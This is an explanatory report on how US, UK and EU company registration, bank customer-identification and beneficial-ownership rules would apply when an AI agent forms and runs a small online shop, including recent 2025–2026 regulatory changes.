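The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require the applicant to name a responsible party on line 7a, who "must be an individual (that is, a natural person), not an entity", with an exception only for government bodies. For a private company like the shop, the responsible party is the person who ultimately owns or controls it and has enough power over its money and assets to direct their use. This rule is much better than Delaware's for finding an accountable human. The freelance assistant could be the communications contact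 but could not honestly be named as the responsible party, and a company that no human controlled would have no one it could truthfully name.

The applicant normally also gives the responsible party's social security number or individual taxpayer number, which the IRS can compare with its records. If the responsible party has neither and is not eligible for one, the applicant can enter "foreign" or "N/A", which leaves the IRS with little more than a name. The IRS issues only one employer identification number per responsible party per day, so the same name cannot quickly be used for hundreds of companies. The company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days.

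The IRS may know who controls Harbour Lamps when the lamp supplier, the registry and the registered agent do not. Taxpayer information is confidential, so the supplier cannot find out from the IRS.

### A UK application, line by line

To form a UK company instead, the agent would apply to Companies House, the UK's company registry. The application for an ordinary private company limited by shares would cover the following.

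- **The company's name and type**, and the part of the UK where it will have its registered office.
- **The office address and an email address** for official messages. The public can see the first but not the second.
- **The business**, as one or more standard codes, such as the code for online retail.
- **The directors.** Each human director gives a name, date of birth, nationality, home address and an address for official mail. The public register leaves out the home address and the exact day of birth.
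- **The first shareholders**, with their names, addresses and the number of shares each will take. They can be humans or entities.
- **The people with significant control**, or a statement that the company has none.
- **Statements** that the founders have complied with the Companies Act and are forming the company for lawful purposes.

The founders also submit a short memorandum in which they agree to form the company, and they can adopt standard articles of association as its internal rules.

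A person with significant control, the UK's version of a beneficial owner, is someone who owns or controls the company. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) lists the main tests as holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, having the power to appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influencing key decisions. A relative who no longer runs a family business but still approves its major decisions can count. If the shop's owner holds all the shares and is the only director, their name appears in the application as director, shareholder and controller, and anyone can look it up for free.

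### Checking the names

For most of its history Companies House, like Delaware, recorded these names without checking them. Since 18 November 2025, the directors of a new company have had to verify their identity before it can register, and its controllers have had to do so within 14 days afterwards. Directors of existing companies had to verify theirs by the date of the company's next annual confirmation statement, which confirms that its details on the register are up to date. Companies House spread these dates over the following 12 months.

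Most people verify their identity online through the government's One Login service. According to *Verify your identity for Companies House*, they need their current address and a suitable photo document, such as a biometric passport from any country or a UK driving licence. They can instead use an authorised provider, such as a registered accountant or formation agent. The accountants' body ICAEW explains that each verified person then receives an 11-digit personal code, which links them to each of their roles.

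By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told Companies House of their verified identity, according to registry figures in *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). On 11 November, a week before the transition ended, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on what the registry called a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*).

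The first two figures count people, while the later ones count companies. Some controllers also have separate deadlines, so the 88.1% figure for companies may not hold for controllers. The total of 12.18 million verifications counts appointments, so a director of five companies is counted five times.

The identity checks improved the register. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that they led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control.

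Directors who ignore the rules first get reminders and a chance to explain themselves. After that they risk financial penalties, prosecution and disqualification. A company with an unverified director also commits an offence, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Companies House plans to put a note on the public register when someone misses the deadline, but had not announced a start date by November 2026.

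The Insolvency Service, a government agency that investigates company misconduct, won its first convictions over directors' identity verification on 16 September 2026. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that a London magistrates' court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs and surcharges. The largest fine went to a director who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue acting as a director. The court also convicted all three because their companies had filed confirmation statements late. Fines this small would hardly deter a fraudster, though disqualification might worry a director with a career to protect.

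The system still has gaps. DLA Piper expected the rules for corporate directors not to start until late 2026 or 2027, though every UK company also needs a human director, who must verify their identity now. People who only file documents will not have to verify theirs before the end of 2027, according to the accountants PKF Francis Clark (2026). A director can therefore give their personal code to whoever prepares the paperwork, which in practice could be an AI agent.

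Verification shows that the named director is a real person who held a valid document, but not that this person makes the company's decisions or has read its filings. A nominee director, who holds the post while someone else gives the instructions, can pass verification as easily as any other director.

### Online formation in the EU

In many EU countries, a notary, court or official examines the founding documents before the company exists. In Germany, the founders of a GmbH traditionally appeared before a notary in person, but since 2022 they have been able to do so by video.

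A 2019 EU directive requires member states to let founders set up private companies entirely online. Founders must identify themselves electronically, and the authorities can require them to appear in person only in particular cases, such as when they suspect a false identity. In January 2026 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced plans for an optional EU-wide company form, known as EU Inc., which founders could register online within 48 hours. An AI agent could easily fill in such an application. Whether a human has to take part will depend on whether the founder must complete the electronic identity check personally or can leave the login to software.

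## Opening a bank account: identifying the customer

Harbour Lamps LLC now has a Delaware certificate and a federal tax number, and the shop's software agent can apply for a bank account in the company's name. Delaware registered the company without asking who owned it, but a bank has to identify its customer and verify that identity, and it can refuse the application.

In the United States, banks' duty to identify customers comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. The Treasury and the banking regulators put it into effect with a rule in 2003. The current version, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires every bank to have a written programme for identifying customers, suited to its size and type of business. Credit unions and trust companies count as banks under the rule.

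### Accounts and customers

An account is a formal banking relationship through which a bank provides financial services. The definitions used by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the US rules against money laundering, include deposit accounts, loans, safe deposit boxes and trust services. They exclude services that involve no such relationship, such as cashing a cheque or selling a money order. The rule also does not cover cryptocurrency that people hold without a bank, although a proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would require issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, to identify their customers.

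The final rule defines the customer as "a person that opens a new account". The Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003) explains that "person" covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and anything else with legal personality. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot be the customer. Government agencies, regulated banks and most listed companies are exempt because they are easy to identify. An existing customer who opens another account is also exempt if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are.

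A special provision covers accounts whose intended owner cannot act in law. If a parent opens an account for a small child, or a member opens one for a bowling league that is not a legal entity, the bank's customer is the human who opens it. The provision was not written with software in mind, but if someone asked a bank to open an account for an AI agent, the bowling league would be the closest comparison, and the bank would have to identify the human who asked.

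### When someone else opens the account

The shop's agent is in a different position, because it is opening an account for someone who can own one. In January 2004 the regulators addressed the same situation with a human agent in FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*. Under the guidance, when an individual uses a power of attorney, a formal authority to act for someone else, to open an account for a competent person, the customer is the named owner of the account and the individual is "merely an agent".

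The guidance is about human agents, so applying it to software is an inference, but a fairly safe one. A human with formal legal authority to act for someone else does not become the customer by filling in the form, so a program that cannot hold such authority is very unlikely to. If the shop's agent applies for an account, the customer is therefore either the owner or Harbour Lamps LLC, depending on whose name it applies in, and the bank must collect and verify that customer's details.

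A bank can also get a customer's details from someone else. The guidance allows it to open a joint account using information that one holder supplies about the others. An AI agent with an honest owner could presumably pass on the owner's name and address in the same way, and the owner could take over if the bank wanted a photograph or a telephone call.

None of this shows that the owner agreed to the account. The rule defines who the customer is, but has no separate test of whether an agent had permission to apply. The closest guidance concerns pension plans. An administrator who cannot find a former employee may have to move that person's pension money to a new bank account. The regulators decided that the former employee becomes a customer only on contacting the bank to claim the money, because until then they have done nothing to open an account and the administrator is not acting as their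 agent. The regulators limited this answer to pension transfers, but it suggests that an account in someone's name requires some act by that person or their agent. An owner who told software to set up and run a shop has probably authorised a bank account, but an owner who only told it to compare banks' fees has not.

The rule that regulators proposed in 2002 would have done more than the final one to identify the people who operate an account. It treated every signatory as a customer, so a bank would have had to verify each employee who could sign for a company. Most banks that commented objected strongly. They said that companies have many signatories, who change often and are rarely present when the account opens, and that employees might not want to give personal details to their employer's bank. Credit card banks added that someone can use another person's card by telephone or online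 without being a signatory, so the check would often miss the actual user.

The regulators dropped the proposal. A bank must now have procedures for obtaining information about the humans who control a company's account, but it needs to use them only when it cannot verify the company in the ordinary ways. It can also decline to open the account. The card banks' point applies even more strongly to software, because an AI agent with the company's password can move the company's money and will never appear on a list of signatories.

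### The four items

Before it opens an account, a bank must obtain four pieces of information.

- **A name.** This means a legal name that the bank can verify, here Harbour Lamps LLC.
- **A date of birth**, if the customer is a human. It helps to distinguish people with the same name.
- **An address.** A human normally gives a home or business street address. The regulators did not want to rely on mailing addresses alone, because investigators should be able to find the customer at a physical place. A company can give its main place of business, a local office or another physical location, so the shop's storeroom might do.
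- **An identification number.** For an American customer this is a taxpayer number, usually a social security number for a human and an Employer Identification Number for a company. A foreign customer can instead give the number of a passport or a similar government document.

A company still waiting for a tax number can open an account if the bank confirms that the company has already applied for one. Credit card issuers have more freedom and may get some of the details from a third party, such as a credit bureau.

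The bank must then verify the customer's identity, but can do so "within a reasonable time after the account is opened". Harbour Lamps might therefore take payments before the bank has finished verifying its identity. Banks often limit the number or value of transactions in the meantime. The regulators set no deadline because the time needed depends on the type of account and on whether the customer is there in person.

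### What a reasonable belief requires

Verification has to give the bank "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", which is well short of certainty. The bank designs its procedures around its own risks, which depend partly on the kinds of account it offers and whether people can open them online.

A bank can verify a customer through documents. For a human, these are normally an unexpired passport, driving licence or other government document with a photograph. For a company, they can be certified articles of incorporation, a business licence or a partnership agreement. Under this part of the rule, the bank may therefore verify Harbour Lamps using only its Delaware certificate, which proves that the company exists.

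To verify a customer's identity, the bank can also contact the customer, ask another bank for a reference, obtain a financial statement, or compare the application with a credit report or public database. It can look for inconsistencies, such as a postcode that does not match the street address. A bank that lets people open accounts without appearing in person must have procedures for such checks, so they are important for an application that software submits online.

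The bank has to confirm only enough of the items to support its belief. In 2003 banks had no official source for checking a taxpayer or passport number. The Social Security Administration has since introduced a service that tells participating banks whether a name, date of birth and social security number match, if the holder consents.

The amount of evidence a bank needs varies with the risk. Under the guidance, a teacher's word can be enough when a bank visits a primary school to let pupils open savings accounts. But the regulators rejected two suggestions that would have weakened the standard for everyone. One was to treat a bank as compliant unless it had notice that something was wrong. The other was to let a bank employee vouch for a new customer, which the regulators thought people might manipulate. The bank must take active steps to identify every new customer, including those who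 look ordinary.

The bank must also keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. It needs to keep the description of any document it relied on, and the results of its other checks, for only five years after making the record. If Harbour Lamps keeps its account for ten years, an investigator may find the name and address from the application but no record of the passport or certificate that supported them. Regulators had first proposed that banks keep copies of the documents, but banks objected to the cost and the risk of identity theft.

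### Forged documents

A bank can reasonably believe it knows who a customer is and still be wrong. In 2003, the Treasury Department and other regulators decided that banks need not check whether the government had validly issued a document. A bank can generally rely on official identification unless there are "obvious indications of fraud". Companies that sold identification technology wanted banks to be required to authenticate documents automatically, but most of the banks and others who commented said that banks had no way to authenticate them. The regulators instead encouraged banks to look at more than one document and to use other evidence as well.

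That compromise assumed that a careful employee would notice a bad forgery. Software can now produce deepfakes, which are convincing fake images of documents and of real or invented faces. FinCEN alerted banks in November 2024, after reports of suspected deepfakes increased, many of them involving identity documents. In April 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that the technology was making fraud cheaper and harder to detect. He urged banks to use AI themselves, including facial recognition and voice analysis, and to watch for behaviour that is unusual for a customer.

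The wording of the 2003 rule can accommodate this advice. A bank's procedures must reflect the risks of the way it opens accounts, so a bank that takes applications online and knows about deepfakes could hardly defend checking only one picture at a glance. The "obvious indications" test is harder to apply to deepfakes because a better forgery is less obvious, so the bank's belief has to rest more on records that the applicant did not supply.

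### The humans behind a company

The bank's customer is a human when the shop's owner opens a personal account. But if Harbour Lamps opens the account, the bank could meet every requirement described so far without learning the owner's name.

FinCEN closed most of this gap with its 2016 customer due diligence rule, which banks have had to follow since May 2018. Banks must identify and verify a company's beneficial owners, meaning the humans who own at least a quarter of it and one human with significant responsibility for controlling it. The rule covers corporations, LLCs, general partnerships and similar foreign entities, as NCUA's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements* explains for credit unions. It does not cover most trusts, according to the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators. A bank need only verify the identity of such a trust, unless it decides that the risk justifies further checks.

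At first, banks had to repeat this exercise whenever a company opened another account, even if it opened several in quick succession. Banks complained that they were collecting the same information over and over. On 13 February 2026 FinCEN issued an order that ended the requirement. FinCEN now requires banks to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners in three situations:

- when the company first opens an account with the bank
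- when the bank knows of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question
- when the bank's own procedures for continuing due diligence require it, given the risk.

The relief is optional, so a bank can keep checking every time. Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements* (2026) notes that when a bank's procedures call for a new check, the bank can also rely on its earlier information if the customer confirms that it is still accurate. The confirmation can be oral, but the bank must keep a record of it and cannot rely on it if the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the information.

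According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, FinCEN judged the change unlikely to undermine the system. For most companies that is probably right, because a second check a month after the first would only produce the same name. But the old rule also gave the bank regular chances to discover that a company had changed hands. Suppose the owner of Harbour Lamps opens one account and then sells the company. The agent, still running the shop for the buyer, applies for a second account at the same bank. The bank may open it relying on the seller's name, unless something makes it suspicious or its procedures require a new check. If the bank does ask whether the information is up to date, the reply may well come from the agent.

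On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write the February order into the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two other changes, which carry out an executive order by President Trump. The proposal would expressly permit banks to ask for information relevant to a beneficial owner's immigration status and right to work, where other risk factors justified it. It would also bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a social security number when identifying a beneficial owner. The Internal Revenue Service issues these numbers to people who need a taxpayer number but are not eligible for a social security number, many of them immigrants.

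The proposal would change only the rules on beneficial owners. An immigrant could therefore still open a personal account with an individual taxpayer number, but a company opening an account at the same bank could not use that number to identify the immigrant as its owner. WilmerHale expects political controversy over the immigration provisions and warns banks that a future administration or Congress may ask them to justify the questions they ask customers. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) notes that the American Bankers Association had strongly supported the February order but was still reviewing the rest of the proposal. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

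### European and international rules

The Financial Action Task Force's standard on customer due diligence is stricter about agents than the American identification rule. When someone claims to act for a customer, the bank should identify them and verify that they have authority to do so. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation contains the same requirement and will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027.

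Both texts refer to a "person" who acts for the customer, and software is not one. When an AI agent submits the application, a bank could conclude that it has nothing to verify, or it could look for the human who set the agent to work and ask for that human's identity and authority. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule much better. It makes no difference when an owner opens a personal account, because the bank has to identify the owner anyway. It would matter if an employee of a large company told an AI agent to open an account in the company's name. Under this reading, a European bank would have to identify the employee, while an American one normally would not.

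The EU regulation is also stricter about timing. A bank must generally verify the customer before the relationship begins. It can open an account earlier, but it must prevent transactions until it has finished its checks. It must then update its information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for the rest. American banks have no fixed interval, and since February 2026 they no longer have to make a routine check at each new account. If Harbour Lamps changed hands without telling anyone, a European bank would still have to ask again by a set date.

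### Monitoring, refusal and closure

Once the account is open, the bank must monitor it for suspicious transactions, report them to FinCEN and, depending on the risk, keep its information about the customer current. To recognize suspicious transactions, it needs some idea of what is normal for the customer. An online lamp shop, for example, should receive many small payments from shoppers and make a few larger ones to suppliers. If it suddenly sent most of its money to an unrelated company abroad, the bank would have reason to ask why. If the bank filed a report, the law would forbid it to tell the customer.

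In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The proposal would make customer due diligence part of a bank's internal controls instead of a separate element, according to Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026). Banks would still need independent testing, staff training and a compliance officer, who would have to be based in the United States.

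Normal account activity is harder to recognise when software is making the transactions. An agent working as intended might change suppliers three times in a night or split an order into dozens of payments because that was cheapest. A bank expecting a small shop run by a person could easily find this suspicious. The bank could also miss a real theft. If a thief gained control of the agent, its instructions would still arrive with the right password, and the bank's verified record of the owner's identity would not help it detect the change.

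The American rules on identifying customers set no standard for which instructions from an AI agent a bank should accept, and none of the three changes in the November proposal addresses this. It is therefore understandable that some banks have started to block all outside agents. This protects the banks but also shuts out agents whose owners authorised them.

Banks can do this because they choose their customers, while Delaware's registry files any certificate that is in order. A bank will hold the customer's money and must answer to regulators if its programme is inadequate. Its written procedures must cover when to refuse an account, how far a customer can use one before verification is complete, when to close one because verification has failed, and when to file a suspicious activity report. A bank can also reconsider a customer years after opening the account, while the registry does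 most of its work when a certificate is filed.

American law leaves much of the decision about what to do with an unverified customer to the bank. The 2003 rule does not require a bank to close the account of a customer whose identity it has failed to verify, and the regulators declined to protect banks from liability under state law if they did close one. A bank that refuses credit must also comply with the laws on discrimination and on notifying applicants. The international standard and the EU regulation are stricter, since a bank that cannot complete its checks must not open the account and must end any existing relationship with the customer.

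A bank's discretion is useful only if the bank exercises it with some care, and researchers have run field experiments to test whether banks do. Customers can also shop around. When regulators were drafting the 2003 rule, several commenters wanted uniform requirements across the financial industry because they thought people would otherwise go to whichever institution seemed to ask the fewest questions. An AI agent could compare institutions much faster than a human, and could do so without any dishonest purpose if its owner had only asked for an account that was quick to open.

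## Beneficial owners: finding the human behind an entity

When Harbour Lamps LLC opens a bank account, the customer is a company, which cannot go to prison or answer an investigator's questions. Under the accountability argument, someone therefore has to find out who the company's beneficial owner is. The Financial Action Task Force's standards use that term for the human who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. Because a beneficial owner must be human, if another company owns Harbour Lamps, the search has to continue up the chain until it reaches a human.

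Lawmakers borrowed the term "beneficial owner" from English trust law, in which a trustee can be the legal owner of a house while the beneficial owner has the right to live in it or take the rent. Money-laundering law uses the term more broadly, so someone who controls a company can be its beneficial owner without receiving any money from it.

Suppose all the shares in a lamp company are in Ruth's name, but she holds them for her brother Sam, who takes the profits and tells her how to vote. Priya is the only director, and Tom, the bookkeeper, can sign for payments. Ruth is the legal owner because her name is on the list of shareholders. Sam is the beneficial owner. Priya has the legal power to run the company, and under some rules that is enough for the bank's form to name her too. Tom is only a signatory, so he can move the company's money but does not own or control the company. An AI agent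 with the account password is in a position closest to Tom's.

In most small companies one human fills all these roles. The tests for beneficial owners are for the companies where that isn't so.

### Ownership and control

FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explained that the American customer due diligence rule is meant to keep criminals and kleptocrats from using the financial system anonymously. The rule's ownership test covers anyone who holds 25% or more of a company's equity, directly or indirectly. Its control test, set out in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, requires one human with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as a chief executive, a treasurer or the managing member of an LLC.

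The bank identifies between one and five people, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*: up to four who each own at least 25% of the company, and one who controls it. The same person can meet both the ownership and control tests. A bank may also look for people with smaller stakes if it thinks the risk justifies it.

Some owners can remain unnamed. If a trust owns a quarter of the company, the bank names the trustee, who may have no right to any of the money. The bank doesn't have to name anyone for a stake held by a listed company or another regulated bank. For a nonprofit corporation, the bank applies only the control test. Some kinds of credit are exempt, so Harbour Lamps could lease a forklift without naming the company's owner, provided the lender pays for the equipment directly and there is no chance of a cash refund.

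The bank must verify the identities of the people named, but it can take the company's word about who owns it unless the bank knows of facts that reasonably call the information into question. If the form names Ruth instead of Sam, a copy of Ruth's passport will satisfy the identity check.

UK companies have to investigate who their people with significant control are. Schedule 1A to the *Companies Act 2006* sets tests for shares and votes (more than 25%) and for power over the board. It also contains several provisions meant to identify the person behind arrangements like Ruth's. A share she holds as Sam's nominee counts as Sam's, and so does a voting right she can use only on his instructions. Where trustees meet one of the conditions, anyone who controls the trust also counts as a person with significant control.

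The remaining UK condition is significant influence or control, whatever its source. According to the government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), someone who can direct a company's activities has control, and someone who can ensure that it generally does what they want has significant influence. They need not be seeking financial gain. A founder who has sold most of their shares, for example, meets the condition if the other shareholders almost always follow their advice on how to vote. Someone who alone can veto the business plan would usually meet it too, but a small investor would not if their veto only protects them from events such as the company being wound up.

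The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more of the shares, votes or other ownership interests, including rights to profits. The directive it replaces set the threshold at more than 25%. The European Commission can lower the threshold for riskier kinds of company, normally to 15% or less. The regulation assesses control separately from ownership. A human controls a company by holding a majority of it, or by other means, such as a power to appoint most of the board or an agreement with other owners.

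### Working out a share

Suppose Sam owns 60% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 50% of the lamp company. The ordinary way to calculate his indirect share of the lamp company is to multiply the two percentages, which gives 30%. That is above 25%, so an American bank must name him.

Under the UK Companies Act, someone with a majority stake in a holding company counts as holding everything that company holds, so Sam has 50% of the lamp company, while someone without a majority stake counts as holding nothing through it. The EU regulation instead multiplies the stakes along each chain of companies and adds the results, but it also covers anyone who controls a company that itself has a large enough stake. All three methods make Sam a beneficial owner, since his stake is 30% even when multiplied, but they can disagree when the stakes are different.

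| What the person owns | US bank rule | UK register | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of a holding company that owns 50% | 30%, named | 50%, named | Named |
| 60% of a holding company that owns 40% | 24%, not named | 40%, named | Named, as the controller of a 40% holder |
| 40% of a holding company that owns 70% | 28%, named | 0%, not named | 28%, named |
| 15% directly, and 30% of a holding company that owns 40% | 27%, named | 15%, not named | 27%, named |
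| Exactly 25% directly | Named | Not named | Named |
| 20% directly, like four other people | Not named | Not named | Not named |

These results cover only the ownership tests, and someone who doesn't meet them may still qualify as a controller. The UK's zero in the third row is also a smaller gap than it seems. If the holding company is British, the person should appear in that company's entry on the register, because they own more than 25% of it.

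The UK approach is better at finding whoever is in charge. A person with 60% of the votes in a holding company decides how it votes its 40% of the lamp company, so in practice that person controls 40% of the votes. The 24% measures only their share of the profits. Multiplication also makes avoidance easier, because each company added to the chain lowers the figure without reducing the person's control. If someone owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a second, which owns 60% of the company at the bottom, the product is 21.6%, although that person can outvote everyone else at every level.

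In the last row, five people own a fifth of the company each, and no ownership test identifies any of them. Under UK rules, if shareholders have arranged in advance to use all or substantially all of their rights jointly, each of them counts as holding the combined total. The five would then count as holding 100% each, and the company would have to report them all. Without such an arrangement, it reports none of them for their shares, even if they usually agree.

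### When nobody owns enough

An American bank must still identify one human behind the five friends' company, because the control test always requires one. The friends can name their chief executive or, if they have none, whichever of them is mainly responsible for running the business.

Under the Financial Action Task Force's standards, a bank looks for a company's beneficial owners in up to three steps. It first looks for humans with a controlling ownership interest, for which the standards give 25% only as an example of a threshold. If it finds none, or doubts that they are really in control, it looks for humans who control the company by other means. If it finds none of those either, it identifies the human who serves as senior managing official.

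The EU has followed this sequence but no longer treats a senior manager identified at the last step as a beneficial owner, as the 2015 directive did. Under the new regulation, the bank must record that it found no beneficial owner and then identify all the senior managing officials. The company must report the same to the central register and give its reasons. This is an improvement because anyone who reads the record can see that the managers are named only because no beneficial owner was found. An American form has no such note about the person named in the control box.

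The UK register has no such last step. Under the statutory guidance, being a director, even the sole director, does not by itself amount to significant influence or control. If a company investigates and finds no person with significant control, it reports that it has none. Its directors still appear on the public register, but only as directors.

### When software makes the decisions

Suppose first that one person owns all of Harbour Lamps and the AI agent makes every management decision. The ownership tests identify the right person, because they don't depend on who manages the company. The owner's name goes on the form whether or not they take part in running the shop. Most shops of this kind would probably have a single owner, so the law on beneficial owners works better for companies run by AI than one might expect.

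If the five friends own the shop equally, the result depends on the control tests, all of which are meant to identify a human. The American test is responsibility for managing the company. A member with the authority to overrule the agent or switch it off has that responsibility, even if they never use the authority, so the friends could truthfully name that member. If all five have equal authority, they can presumably choose which of them to name. The bank would then have the name of a human with real power over the company, but that person might know nothing about any payment the bank wanted to ask about.

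Suppose instead that the friends' company is British, with a sole director who approves whatever the agent proposes. A human in the agent's role would clearly be a person with significant control, because the guidance counts someone outside the board who regularly directs it or whose views influence its decisions. But a person with significant control must be an individual, and the agent is not one. The director does not qualify just by holding the post, so the company would have nobody to report unless a human was directing the agent.

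The company may well have a controller. If one of the friends writes the agent's instructions and the director always adopts the results, that friend is directing the board through the software and should be on the register. The firm that supplies the agent is harder to classify. Suppliers and professional advisers do not normally count, but the guidance makes an exception for a role that differs materially from the usual one. Keeping the software running is ordinary supply work, but a supplier that changes the agent's goals, and with them what the shop does, has gone well beyond that. If the agent works from a general instruction that nobody has revised since the company began, there may be no controller.

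In the EU, the bank would end up identifying the company's senior managers, meaning the humans who have executive functions on its management body and those who answer to that body for day-to-day management. The bank could still name a director who leaves everything to software, because that person still holds the position.

The American rule also gives a human a role when the account opens. The bank obtains the beneficial owners' details from "the individual opening the account", who must certify that they are accurate to the best of that individual's knowledge. An AI agent can fill in the form, but it is not an individual and cannot give the certificate, so a careful bank would want the owner or an employee to do so. A click on a page the agent has prepared can be enough, and the rule does not require the bank to verify the certifier's identity. But knowingly certifying a false name is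 lying to a bank, which is a serious crime, and nothing in Delaware's process for forming an LLC exposes a named owner to that liability.

### Who keeps the information

Once somebody has identified the beneficial owner, the information can be in three places, and each is useful to different people.

A company is best placed to know who controls it. A UK company can demand information from anyone it believes to be a controller. If that person does not reply, the company can freeze their shares, which stops them from voting or selling the shares or collecting dividends on them. But an investigator who asks the company may alert the person under investigation. UK companies used to keep their own registers of controllers, but since November 2025 they have only had to report this information to Companies House.

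The advantage of bank records is that banks check identities and can lose money and their licences if they do so badly. But the records are confidential, and an investigator has to know which bank to ask. A company with no account in the country leaves no such record there.

The third possibility is a central register run by the state. It lets an investigator look up a company in minutes without alerting anyone, or search by person for every company that someone controls. Its weakness is that it relies on what companies choose to file. The EU and the UK reduce this problem by making banks report when the register doesn't match what they learn from their customers.

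In 2022 the Financial Action Task Force revised its standard on companies. Countries must now require companies to hold accurate, current information on their beneficial owners. They must also have either a public body that holds this information, such as a register, or an alternative that gives the authorities equally efficient access. The United States was building a central register at the time but has since given up most of it.

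### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto. The Act targeted anonymous shell companies, which have no significant operations and can hide who is behind them. It required companies to give FinCEN each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and a copy of an identity document. The tests for who counted as an owner resembled those for banks, with a 25% ownership threshold, but companies had to name every human with substantial control instead of just one. The database was open to law enforcement, other authorities and, with the customer's consent, banks, but not to the public.

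The Act exempted 23 kinds of entity, most of them regulated or large. A business with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States and over $5 million in sales there was exempt, for example. Companies like Harbour Lamps, a new LLC with no staff, had to report.

FinCEN issued the detailed rule in September 2022, and reporting began on 1 January 2024. The rule covered about 32.6 million companies, according to *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026), and about 10 million reports had arrived by December 2024. By then the Act was being challenged in court, and federal judges in two Texas cases suspended it nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted one of these orders in January 2025, but the other kept the requirement on hold until 18 February, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S.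 Companies* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the requirement against US citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule exempted them on 26 March 2025.

The constitutional challenges have so far failed. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Act was on its face within Congress's power to regulate commerce and did not violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Small-business groups took the matter to the Supreme Court, even though their members no longer had to report. One group's reason was that a future administration could otherwise revive the requirement, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. On 5 October 2026 the Court declined to hear either of the two cases before it, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined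 by US Supreme Court* (2026). The Act therefore remains law, although hardly any companies now have to report under it.

### The rule of August 2026

FinCEN made the exemption permanent with a final rule announced on 11 August 2026 and published three days later. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises the changes. Domestic companies do not report. Companies formed abroad must still report if they have registered to do business in a US state, but they leave out any beneficial owner who is a US person and any US person who helped them register.

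What a company must report therefore depends on where its founders formed it and on who owns it, as these examples show.

- A Delaware LLC with an American owner reports nothing.
- A Delaware LLC with a French owner also reports nothing.
- A French company that registers in Delaware and has a French owner must report itself and the owner, within 30 days of registering.
- A French company that registers in Delaware and has an American owner must report itself, but names no owner.
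- A French company that sells lamps to Americans without registering in any state reports nothing.

Foreign investment funds have a simpler duty. According to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026), a fund names only the non-American controller with the most authority over its strategy, and names nobody if only Americans control it.

According to Randall, FinCEN estimates that about 28,000 foreign companies still have to report, less than 0.1% of the original number. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 20,000 for the interim rule, which had nearly the same scope.

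FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about domestic companies and US persons, which affects some 15 million reports. It plans to go through the database only once, using clues such as a US passport or driving licence to decide who is a US person, and will not delete information that companies file after 10 February 2027.

### Reasons and objections

The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies, with the written agreement of the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. According to the interim rule in the Federal Register (2025), the Treasury must find that reports from those companies "would not serve the public interest" and would not be "highly useful" to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The Treasury made both findings for every domestic company.

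The Treasury's main reason for ending domestic reporting is cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called reporting a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said that ending it would not compromise national security. When commenters objected that Congress had wanted broad coverage, the Treasury replied that the Act calls for a balance between useful information and the burden of supplying it (Leddy, 2026, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). FinCEN estimated in 2022 that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report, a modest sum for one shop that adds up to billions of dollars across the country. Owners also risked heavy penalties for not filing, and many had never heard of the Act.

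The government can also point out that banks still run their own checks on beneficial owners, which FinCEN reaffirmed in August as an important control. Those checks probably work for Harbour Lamps, since an online shop can do little without a bank account. But shell companies are commonly used to own paintings or stakes in other companies, and they can do that without ever dealing with an American bank.

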